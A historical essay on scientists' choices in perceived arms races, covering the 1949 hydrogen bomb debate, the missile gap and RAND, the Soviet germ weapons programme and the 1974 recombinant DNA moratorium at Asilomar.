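In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a weapon that Germany, the feared rival during the war, had never built. Some American physicists responded by calling for a far more powerful weapon. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to start fusion in heavy hydrogen. The fuel is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, with no upper limit. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had pursued the idea since 1942, wanted a crash programme to build one. Several senior veterans of the wartime project thought nobody should build it, but by the summer of 1951 some of them were helping to do so.

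### What the committee advised

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the American bomb programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, met on 29 and 30 October with eight of its nine members present. None would endorse the effort.

They all objected to the hydrogen bomb because of its size. Nobody could confine a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs to military targets, so using it would take the extermination of civilians much further than the atomic bomb had. They did not object to nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they asked for more fissile material and for atomic bombs that armies could use on the battlefield. They stressed that only full-scale tests could show whether a hydrogen bomb worked, but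 they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing one within five years.

The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted it to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced" and that it might become a weapon of genocide. They also argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from starting their own, and that if the Russians ever used such a bomb, America could do comparable damage with its atomic bombs. They thought that by holding back, the country might set an example that limited war.

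The other two, Fermi and Rabi, used stronger moral language but made their renunciation conditional. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that even without inspectors, the United States could probably detect another country's test, and could retaliate with atomic bombs. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the decision, reports that Fermi reluctantly concluded that America would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did.

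Glenn Seaborg, the absent member, leaned the other way. He wrote in a letter to Oppenheimer, quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that he would have to hear some good arguments before he found the courage to recommend against the programme.

Most of these men had changed their minds before. Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended work on a hydrogen bomb in 1944. In September 1945, after Hiroshima, they and two colleagues advised that it would be better to lose a war than to win it with such a weapon. By 1947 Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the work again. In 1949 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos, both took out a patent on the device and came out against it.

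President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would try to develop the bomb, and he forbade officials to discuss it publicly. The next day he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviets. On 10 March he secretly approved preparations for production, though nobody yet knew whether the bomb could work.

### Bethe

Teller asked Bethe to return to Los Alamos in October 1949, and Bethe refused after talking it over with friends. Later that month the committee called him as a technical witness. He recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)* that he volunteered his opinion that "one should not do it". After Truman's announcement, he and eleven other physicists called for a pledge that America would never use the hydrogen bomb first. He made his case on television and wrote an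 article for Scientific American. On 14 February he told the director of Los Alamos that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", but added that his decision might change if war broke out.

War broke out in Korea in June, and Bethe began consulting on the project that summer. He said in his *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954) that he had joined mainly in the hope of proving the bomb impossible. Such a proof would have applied to the Soviets as well and protected the United States better than any weapon.

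That hope was reasonable in 1950. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found errors in the calculations behind Teller's design, and further work that summer made the design look worse. But studying why a design fails is also good preparation for finding one that works. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a new approach that used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. That June, Bethe presented the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission and its advisers at a meeting in Princeton, because Teller thought Oppenheimer and Rabi would take it better from Bethe. Bethe then led theoretical work on the bomb and spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953.

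Bethe's later explanations differ in emphasis. In 1954 he wrote an account that stayed classified for decades and was published in 1982 as *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*. In it he still called the bomb a calamity, but held that anyone already in a race "clearly must endeavor to win it". The encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans* quotes the excuse he wrote in 1968, "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would", and reports that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

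The excuse that someone else would have done the work is weak for a man of Bethe's ability, because Los Alamos was desperate for theorists. The physicist John Wheeler called the shortage "terrifying" in March 1951 while trying to recruit Richard Feynman, who turned him down. Kenneth Ford, who joined as a young man partly to follow Wheeler, could name only three senior physicists who signed up full time, according to the National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department*. Bethe maintained that extra people would have made no difference before the new design, because there was nothing sound for them to work on. But there was plenty to do afterwards, and he recalled major theoretical difficulties early in 1952, when he was at the laboratory and Teller had already left.

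### Fermi and Oppenheimer

Fermi also went to Los Alamos in 1950, where he and Ulam calculated that fusion would probably die out rather than spread through the fuel. When Teller told the advisory committee that autumn that better data might improve the prospects, Fermi replied that it would more likely confirm the bad news. So his first work on the project after condemning the bomb gave the government a reason to drop it. He continued to advise after the new design appeared. Fermi died in 1954 and seems to have left no explanation of why he took part. He may have done so because, even in 1949, he had not accepted that the United States should renounce the bomb unless the Soviets did too. But nobody had asked the Soviets to join the proposed pledge, so he could not have known that they would refuse.

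Oppenheimer stayed on as the committee's chairman and did not return to Los Alamos. He gave recruiters little help, and late in 1950 a panel he led advised giving priority to atomic bombs. Then, at the Princeton meeting, he warmly supported the new design. He explained his support in 1954, at the hearing that cost him his security clearance. He testified that people who come across something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and leave the debate over its use until they have made it work. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb.

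Oppenheimer made the remark, now famous as a confession, while defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the programme, so he had reason to sound enthusiastic. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that under cross-examination he conceded that the statement he signed in 1949 had opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort. He also kept arguing after the design became "sweet". In 1952 he sat on a State Department panel that tried to stop the first full-scale test, hoping for an agreement with the Soviets to ban such tests, but the test went ahead on 1 November.

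### Which explanation fits the dates?

| Period | Events | Bethe | Fermi | Oppenheimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1949 | The committee advises against the bomb | Refuses to join | Signs the minority statement | Signs the majority statement |
| January to March 1950 | Truman decides to go ahead | Refuses again and campaigns in public | Remains on the committee | Remains chairman |
| Summer and autumn 1950 | War begins in Korea, and the old design looks worse | Starts consulting | Calculates at Los Alamos | Favours atomic bombs |
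| Spring and summer 1951 | Teller and Ulam find a new design | Works to build the bomb | Attends the Princeton meeting | Supports the design |

Truman's decision cannot by itself explain Bethe's return, because Bethe fought the decision in public for weeks. When he visited Los Alamos around 1 April, he was still defending the committee's advice, to almost universal hostility. He returned after the Korean War began, as he had warned in February that he might. But early that summer he also learned of Ulam's discouraging results, which made it more plausible that he could prove the bomb impossible. Either the war or these results could explain the timing. Fermi's move also came after both Truman's decision and the start of the war, so we can't tell from the dates which of the two influenced him.

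The new design explains why Bethe went from hoping the bomb would fail to helping it succeed, and why Oppenheimer supported it, but it came too late to explain why Bethe and Fermi started working on the bomb. Galison and Bernstein consider the design the real turning point for most of the scientists, though they think the war had already ended open opposition.

A technical breakthrough can change minds for different reasons. Oppenheimer's remark suggests that an elegant solution is hard to resist. If that was his reason, it does not answer the objection he signed in 1949, that the bomb would be too destructive. A working design made that objection more pressing. Bethe's reason, as he recalled in 1982, was that once it was clear how to build the bomb, it was obvious that the Russians could presumably do it too. This is a better argument, but it does not fit easily with his *Memorandum on the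 History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952), which describes the discovery as the product of inspiration and a series of accidents. That would have made it hard to predict when, or whether, Soviet physicists would repeat it.

### Sakharov and the Soviet bomb

In June 1948, more than a year before the American debate, the Soviet government assigned the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* dates Sakharov's proposal for a new kind of thermonuclear device to the same year. So by late 1949 the Soviets had a theoretical programme and at least one promising idea, but they had only just tested an atomic bomb and were years from a hydrogen bomb.

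The Soviets tested a device that used some fusion in August 1953. Bethe, who chaired the American committee that analysed the test, insisted that it was not a true hydrogen bomb. The Soviets tested their first true one in November 1955, three years after the American test. Fuchs's spying probably helped them less than officials feared, since in 1946 he could have passed on only Teller's early design, which did not work.

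Sakharov turned down bomb work in 1946 and 1947 because he did not want to leave fundamental science or Tamm, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. In 1948 nobody asked for his consent, and he later wrote that he had no real choice. But in an account in The New York Review of Books, he writes that he had no doubt that a Soviet superweapon was vital for his country and for the balance of power, and that the immensity of the task carried him away.

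He had other motives too. He called the work a theoretician's paradise. *Patriotic Work*, a harsh review in the London Review of Books, repeats the phrase and describes him as blindly absorbed. He knew that the project took money from a hungry country and used forced labour. In a passage quoted by the Luxembourg Forum, he says this drove him to work so that the sacrifices would not be in vain. Such reasoning can keep a person working on any project, and it gets stronger as the sacrifices grow.

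Sakharov became a leading critic of the Soviet government but never renounced this work. He thought the balance of terror might have helped to prevent a third world war. He also doubted that American restraint would have worked as an example. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen it "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and exploited it either way. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1949 and did not speak for Stalin, but he knew the system well. His judgement counts heavily against the committee majority's hope of leading by example.

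It counts less against Fermi and Rabi, whose plan did not rely on Soviet goodwill. Bethe argued that if the Soviets had refused the pledge, they would have been embarrassed and reluctant American scientists would have joined the project enthusiastically. If they had signed and cheated, a test would have revealed it. Waiting for an answer would have carried some risk, but in 1954 Bethe judged that the United States would have been in quite a good position even if only the Soviets had a hydrogen bomb. He used press figures that put the Soviet device at one megaton and large American atomic bombs at half a megaton. So a rival was racing in 1949, but it is doubtful that losing would have been disastrous, and nobody had tested whether an agreement was possible.

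### Advising, then accepting the decision

Teller argued in March 1950 that scientists should find out how nature works and let the people and their elected representatives decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Bethe disagreed with him about the bomb but held a similar view of who should decide. He wrote in 1954 that the choice was too big for scientists or the Atomic Energy Commission, and that their duty was to make sure the president understood it. Bethe cooperated once Truman had decided and there was a sound technical programme.

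The physicists were not elected, and Truman had to weigh alliances and Soviet intentions as well as physics. An adviser who loses the argument and then quietly slows the work is making a decision that belongs to someone else. Lewis Strauss, a former commissioner who favoured the bomb, complained that relying on Oppenheimer was like giving a campaign to a commander who did not want to fight.

But accepting that a government may build a weapon does not oblige any individual scientist to help. Truman did not conscript Bethe, and Feynman declined to take part without usurping anyone's authority. Deference to the government is a good reason not to sabotage a programme, but a much weaker reason to join one. Teller had also lobbied hard for the decision he then asked others to defer to.

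The argument also depends on the public being able to judge and correct its government, which secrecy made difficult. In polls, Americans were split almost evenly at the end of January 1950. By March, 68% wanted to seek international control before going ahead, though most expected the attempt to fail. That month, Truman secretly approved preparations for production. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, thought misinformation had made sensible discussion impossible.

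Advisers must also be able to give unwelcome advice safely. Bethe testified that after Truman's decision, Oppenheimer strictly obeyed the order not to discuss the committee's reasons, even with Bethe himself. Oppenheimer lost his clearance anyway, in a case built largely on his opposition to the bomb. In June 1954 the council of the American Physical Society warned that an adviser who fears such treatment may give advice that is "politically safe rather than technically valid", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

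By 1995 Bethe had come to put more weight on individual scientists refusing to work on nuclear weapons. On the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, he wrote that scientists could still influence whether nuclear development continued "by withholding their skills", and he called on those in every country to stop this work (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005, *Hans in War and Peace*).

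## The missile gap and the Soviet germ weapons programme: racing against rivals who were not

When American physicists were arguing about the hydrogen bomb, Soviet physicists were already working on one. By the end of the 1950s, many American experts believed they were losing another race, this time to build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union to the United States. In 1961 they learned that the Soviets had only a handful. Over the next two decades, thousands of Soviet scientists worked in secret on germ weapons. Many of them believed they were keeping up with an American programme, but it had ended in 1969.

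### Where the number 500 came from

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The next month, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces this number to the agencies' earlier, mistaken forecast of 500 long-range Soviet bombers. When the bombers did not appear, Air Force Intelligence applied the same number to missiles.

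The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts believed him. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history that stayed secret for decades, compares the forecasts of February 1960 with what analysts established later.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
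|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Main forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The Soviets did want ICBMs. They built few of their first model because it was hard to handle, and they were developing better ones. But the Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back. Judging by how few they built, the Soviets were not trying to do this.

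### Ellsberg at RAND

Daniel Ellsberg wrote a school essay against nuclear weapons in 1944. In the summer of 1958, as a young economist, he went to work at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation sponsored by the US Air Force, and he joined permanently the next year. He thought nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and that the only way to prevent one was to make sure the United States could always retaliate after a surprise attack. *Are you really in a race?* quotes at length from his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), which describes a working life that gave him little opportunity to doubt the Soviet threat.

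Ellsberg found his colleagues as clever as any group he had ever met, and blunt. When he gave an opinion at his first meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg felt a warm glow and thought he had found a home. People who argue all day can easily believe that they have tested all their assumptions, but Ellsberg recalls that his colleagues simply assumed the Soviets had far more missiles than the United States.

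Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND, reading secret studies at night, and at lunch the analysts talked only about work. They believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or even the president, a belief he calls "an enlivening burden". He and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. When his former adviser at Harvard accused him of selling out for a high salary, Ellsberg replied that he would gladly do the work without pay.

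A Commonweal review of the memoir is less charitable and calls nuclear war the analysts' obsession "and also their meal ticket". Both descriptions may be right. A man who turns down a pension because he expects to die in a nuclear war sincerely believes in the danger. But RAND depended on government contracts, so it had little incentive to look for evidence that the danger was small.

Secrecy made RAND's analysts feel better informed than outsiders while keeping the best information from them. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its national estimates to contractors, so RAND got its figures from the Air Force, and almost nobody at RAND knew that the Army and Navy expected far fewer Soviet missiles. The analysts tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They thought this was more than reasonable, although some intelligence agencies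 were predicting 50.

### Who gained from the high estimates

A large Soviet missile force would give the Air Force a reason to ask for more bombers and missiles, because it would have more targets to hit and more losses to allow for. It would also help Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to become president, used the missile gap to attack the Eisenhower administration. According to The American Prospect (1994), the gap was a critical election theme for the Democrats by 1960. Their candidate, John F. Kennedy, won the election.

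In August 1958 Symington took Thomas Lanphier, a Convair executive and his own former assistant, to see Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA. Lanphier had heard from contacts in the Air Force that the Soviets were testing many more ICBMs than the CIA admitted. Dulles's staff checked and found only six tests. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could call it reliable, so six were hard to reconcile with the forecast that the Soviets would have a hundred missiles in the next year or two. Lanphier suspected that the CIA had missed some tests, but over the following months Dulles and his staff came to suspect, correctly, that the forecast was wrong.

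The low estimates also served the interests of the Army and Navy, which were competing with the Air Force for money. Their estimates came closest to the truth. In 1960 they expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, and by June 1961 only "a few". Ellsberg told The Real News Network that his Air Force colleagues considered these estimates treasonous, a trick to hold down the Air Force's budget. A motive to mislead is a good reason to check an estimate, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong. The Navy also had less credibility because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

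### Four missiles

By 1960 there was a good deal of evidence that the Soviets were not rushing to build missiles, but most of it was the absence of expected signs. That spring a working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. A CIA analyst worked out that the forecasts implied as many as 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them. But American U-2 spy planes had not covered the whole country, and some Air Force officers maintained that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries.

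President Eisenhower did not believe in the missile gap, because he had seen the U-2 intelligence and knew how the bomber forecast had gone wrong. But he would not reveal the secret flights to defend himself, so the people with the best reasons to doubt the gap could not share those reasons with Congress, the public or RAND.

Satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. On 21 September a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg, who then worked at the Pentagon, remembers the figure as four, which matches the CIA's later count. The United States had about forty ICBMs.

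Ellsberg had no clearance for the satellite programme and heard the news only because someone broke the rules. He realised that the Soviets could have built many more missiles since 1957 and had chosen not to, so they were probably not bent on world conquest as Hitler had been. The case for racing had assumed that the Soviets were racing too and that nobody could make an agreement with them. The first assumption was false, and the second had lost much of its support.

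He says he could not tell his colleagues at RAND, because they would all have lost their access to secrets. He influenced a speech that Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, gave on 21 October to let the Soviets know that the Americans had seen through the bluff. But he did not resign. He had already changed his mind about American war plans that spring, when he learned that the military expected an American first strike to kill about 600 million people. The Arms Control Association reports that preventing such a plan became the main purpose of his life. Ten years later he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of American decisions on Vietnam. He wrote of his time at RAND, "Unintentionally, yet inexcusably, we made our country and the world less safe."

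Secrecy explains much of the original error but less of the American build-up that continued after it was corrected. On 25 September 1961, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported in The Washington Post that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs. Ellsberg recounts that an official group studied whether the planned American forces were still adequate, and that nobody in it asked whether they might be too large. He also says that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, could justify only about 400 missiles but expected Congress to impeach him if he bought fewer than 1,000, the number the United States settled on.

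### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and convert its facilities to peaceful work, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Britain had proposed a treaty to ban the weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text, which dropped Britain's verification provisions. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Leitenberg notes in *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996) that the Soviet Union would not consider inspections on its own territory until 1986.

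The Soviet germ weapons programme dated from the 1920s. Around the time the Soviets signed the treaty, or soon after, they set up most of the institutes that violated it. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director for the four years before he left, told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, 1999).

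Soviet officials had some reason to suspect the Americans of cheating. They knew that the United States had run a large germ weapons programme, and from about 1965 American intelligence used double agents to feed them false information about it. After Nixon's announcement, the agents also claimed that the United States had kept a secret programme going. Officials in Washington stopped the deception in mid-1971.

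How much these lies mattered is uncertain. Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think the lies may have led to a massive expansion of one Soviet weapon. But slides on the same history from the University of Maryland (2013) acknowledge that none of the available papers from the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, mention the American stories, and none of the historians' informants had heard of them.

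The slides also offer explanations that don't depend on the Soviets being mistaken about their rival. In 1971 a group of leading scientists wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee suggesting that new biological techniques could produce better weapons, apparently because they wanted money for research in molecular genetics. Some officials may have seen the American withdrawal as a chance to get ahead. If that was the main motive, the leaders were knowingly exploiting American restraint while telling their staff that they were in a race.

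### What the staff knew, and what refusing cost

Officials told scientists at the Defence Ministry's institutes about the treaty and said, "US is doing it; your job is to defend the Motherland." Scientists at Biopreparat say nobody told them about it. Pravda, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had taken effect but did not print the article that contained the ban. Officers of the KGB, the security service, gave occasional briefings on the American threat but never presented evidence.

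Alibek, an army doctor, knew about the treaty early in his career. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) recounts that a KGB officer told him both countries had signed it and the Americans were lying. Alibek readily believed this because he had been taught at school and in the army that the capitalist countries wanted to destroy the Soviet Union. He justified the work to himself as matching the enemy's deceit.

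Compartmentalisation left other staff with less to justify. Each institute told outsiders that it did civilian work and told most of its staff that their research was defensive. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was for weapons, and at Vector, a large virus institute, they numbered 30 of the 4,200 employees. But Igor Domaradsky, who headed Biopreparat's research council, said in effect that only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for. If he was right, many of the staff could have guessed, and not being officially told does little to excuse them.

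Refusing was much harder in the Soviet programme than at RAND, where an analyst could resign and teach economics. Two KGB departments in each institute controlled its security, records and communications, so even finding out whether a colleague shared one's doubts was risky. The two best-known people to break with the programme both ended up abroad. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. Alibek told RFE/RL that he left his post and returned to his native Kazakhstan, where he came under intense pressure to resume weapons work. He refused, his position became intolerable, and he left for the United States. He broke with the programme as the Soviet Union was collapsing, and a scientist who refused in the 1970s would have had fewer places to go.

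### The visit to Fort Detrick

After destroying its weapons, the United States invited Soviet ministers to see its converted facilities, but they dismissed the offer. Some twenty years later, Alibek was among the Soviet visitors to Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of American germ weapons research. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Selling the threat of bioterrorism" (2007) dates his visit to 11 December 1991, though Leitenberg's 1996 paper puts a Russian visit there in mid-1992. By then the laboratory was doing research that the treaty allowed, on how to protect troops from germ warfare. Alibek writes in *Biohazard* that the trip convinced him that the Americans had no weapons programme. He resigned soon afterwards and fled to the United States within a year.

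He is not an ideal witness. By his own count he later won about $28 million in American government grants and contracts for himself or his employers, and in 2003 he said he had no doubt that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Philip Russell, a retired general, trusted his first-hand knowledge of Soviet production but found him "more fanciful than precise" on some other matters. As a defector, he also had a reason to say that his former government deceived him. But other Soviet scientists also reported hearing that the Americans were doing the same work.

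The visits did not change the minds of the people in charge. In 1992 two of the programme's leaders still recommended that Russia continue it. President Yeltsin decreed an end to the programme that April, but American officials doubted for years that the military had obeyed.

A Soviet official in 1972 could reasonably have wanted regular inspections, because a visit to one laboratory cannot prove that a large country has no secret programme. But inspections would have had to cover Soviet sites too, and his own government had ruled them out. Ordinary scientists had no way to check what the KGB told them. Even Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, depended on people with a stake in the programme. In May 1990 the party secretary for the defence industry described the programme to him in a memo and assured him that the Americans were doing the same.

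### Belfield's three lessons

Haydn Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?*, groups the missile gap and the Soviet germ programme with the race against the German bomb. In these mistaken races, he argues, clever and often well-meaning people hurried because they thought a dangerous rival was ahead, and the main result was that the danger arrived sooner. He also includes the bomber gap of the mid-1950s, when the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers while the Soviets produced only 93 of the model that worried the Americans most. Belfield wrote for people who work on AI because Ellsberg's account of RAND reminded him of their long hours and sense of mission. He worried that an exaggerated fear of a Chinese project might one day lead them to support a rushed American one.

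His first lesson is to make sure the rival is racing before joining or promoting a race. The second is to be careful when officials insist on secrecy. People who fear losing their clearances keep quiet, and clearance holders can also be flattered into thinking that outsiders have nothing to teach them. Ellsberg wrote that his clearances had been his "undoing".

Belfield's third lesson is that scientists should not give up their power too easily, because governments cannot run these projects without them. One reader replied that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but in the service of a mistaken belief. Belfield clarified that experts should not treat a race as inevitable, and should be willing to leave if they learn there isn't one. He cites Ellsberg's father, a factory designer who left the hydrogen bomb programme and, like Rotblat at Los Alamos, kept quiet about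 it.

The missile gap probably brought American ICBMs forward by less than the roughly five years Belfield thinks plausible. The Americans tested one unsuccessfully in June 1957, two months before the first Soviet success, so they were already well on the way to building one. Fear of the gap better explains how many missiles they built than when they built them.

### When the rival is real

Another reader objected that Belfield had drawn his lessons from two cases that fitted them and mentioned cases of the opposite mistake only in passing. Belfield agreed that he had not shown whether people more often overestimate or underestimate their rivals, and said he had meant to offer a cautionary tale. He suspects that overestimation is more common, since fear and military budgets both encourage it, but nobody has counted the cases.

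Governments and experts have also underestimated their rivals. American intelligence expected the Soviets to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but they needed four. An American estimate of 1954 showed no knowledge of specific Soviet germ weapons programmes, and in 1963 analysts still could not identify any mass production. After 1972 many arms control experts assumed that the treaty had solved the problem. The American government began to report Soviet violations in 1984, but the scale of the programme became clear only when Pasechnik defected. The assumption that the Soviets were not racing, though correct for missiles, would have been wrong for germ weapons.

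A third reader accused Belfield of hindsight, arguing that people who are very uncertain about a rival have to consider how bad it would be to lose. Belfield accepted this for the atomic scientists from 1939 to 1942 and for the missile race from 1957 to 1959. He found it more striking that better information in 1944 and 1961 did not stop either build-up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* also accepts that some hurried programmes are justified, and recommends better intelligence about rivals' capabilities and intentions. It warns that software may be harder to verify than traditional military technology.

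But even a country that knows its rival is racing still has to decide whether to race. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union built a large germ weapons programme while the United States had none. The United States could still deter an attack with its nuclear weapons, and historians have not been able to establish what the Soviet military intended to do with its germ weapons. If American officials had known about the programme in 1975, they would have had good reason to demand inspections and improve their defences, but much less reason to start making germ weapons again.

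## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: biologists who stopped their own work

In July 1974, while the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, eleven American biologists publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone some of the most promising experiments in their field. Several of them could have done those experiments themselves. In December 2024, a second group warned that nobody should ever build bacteria out of mirror-image molecules, which some of its members had hoped to do. Neither technology had hurt anyone yet, and no government had told the scientists to stop.

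### Berg's experiment

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They use enzymes to cut DNA at particular points, often leaving "sticky" ends to which another piece can attach. A researcher can attach a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, its descendants carry the gene too. Drug companies now make human insulin this way.

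Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz began the study in December 1970, according to Yi (2025), and described the plan in summer 1971 at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The history of science magazine Distillations reports that she already feared success could be a step towards eugenics. SV40 made hamster cells grow out of control, and nobody knew whether it could cause cancer in people. Robert Pollack, a young cancer researcher at the laboratory, worried that a gut bacterium might spread it.

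Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971. Berg dismissed his worries after a tense conversation, but then talked to friends and colleagues and gave up the experiment a few months later (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). He sacrificed little by doing so, because he continued the work that interested him more, putting bacterial genes into SV40 so that the virus could carry them into animal cells. That work helped him win a Nobel Prize in 1980.

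Berg's decision did not bind anyone else. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had put a plasmid with an antibiotic resistance gene into *E. coli*, and the gene still worked. Other laboratories asked for plasmids, and some planned the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. Biologists who heard about the new technique at a conference that summer appealed to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, who asked Berg for advice.

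### Seven months

Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT in April 1974, and they agreed to ask for a temporary halt. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in Science on 26 July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics that they did not already resist. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They did not ask anyone to stop joining other animal DNA to plasmids, but wrote that such work should "not be undertaken lightly", as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes. Cohen and Boyer, who had done most to make the experiments possible, both signed the letter.

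The halt was voluntary and nobody policed it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that some scientists protested but all of them observed it. Nobody could have checked every laboratory, but the claim is plausible because researchers often got their plasmids from one another, and anyone who published a result from a deferred experiment would have revealed the violation. Soviet weapons scientists, who did not publish, had begun to use recombinant DNA before the halt ended.

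Berg and his colleagues had asked for the delay to last until scientists had tried to assess the hazards. About 150 people, mostly scientists but also some lawyers, met to do this from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They let most experiments go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and agreed that some were still too dangerous to do. *Trust in Science* describes this as refining and partly lifting the ban. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules that sorted experiments by risk. The original halt had lasted seven months, and the official rules came almost two years after it began.

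The pause might not have lasted much longer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter, but at Asilomar he opposed both the pause and any declaration. So did Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate. Niels Jerne, who directed an immunology institute in Basel, accepted a place on the organising committee but took no part. He had told a magazine in August 1974 that his laboratory's plan to put human antibody genes into a bacterium would be "entirely harmless". Scientists who thought like this gave up relatively little by observing a short halt that ended with a meeting.

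### What Asilomar left out

Most of the people who assessed the danger at Asilomar wanted to get back to work. Cobb writes that Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that included opponents of genetic engineering, submitted a document that most people "just read and threw away", according to Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers. None of the group's members attended, and one said that a single left-winger among 150 people would have been a set-up.

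In Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the historian Luis Campos says that participants at the meeting discussed technical matters and not the people whom the technology would affect, and that they began to draw up guidelines only when the lawyers mentioned liability. If he is right, the scientists acted partly out of fear of lawsuits, and not only out of the sense of responsibility for which they are usually credited.

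A narrow agenda has some merit. When Berg presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued about the ethics of genetic engineering until midnight, and he could not get them to talk about health hazards. A conference that took on every ethical question might have ended without any rules. Biologists were also the right people to estimate whether a bacterium could escape and survive, but they had no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

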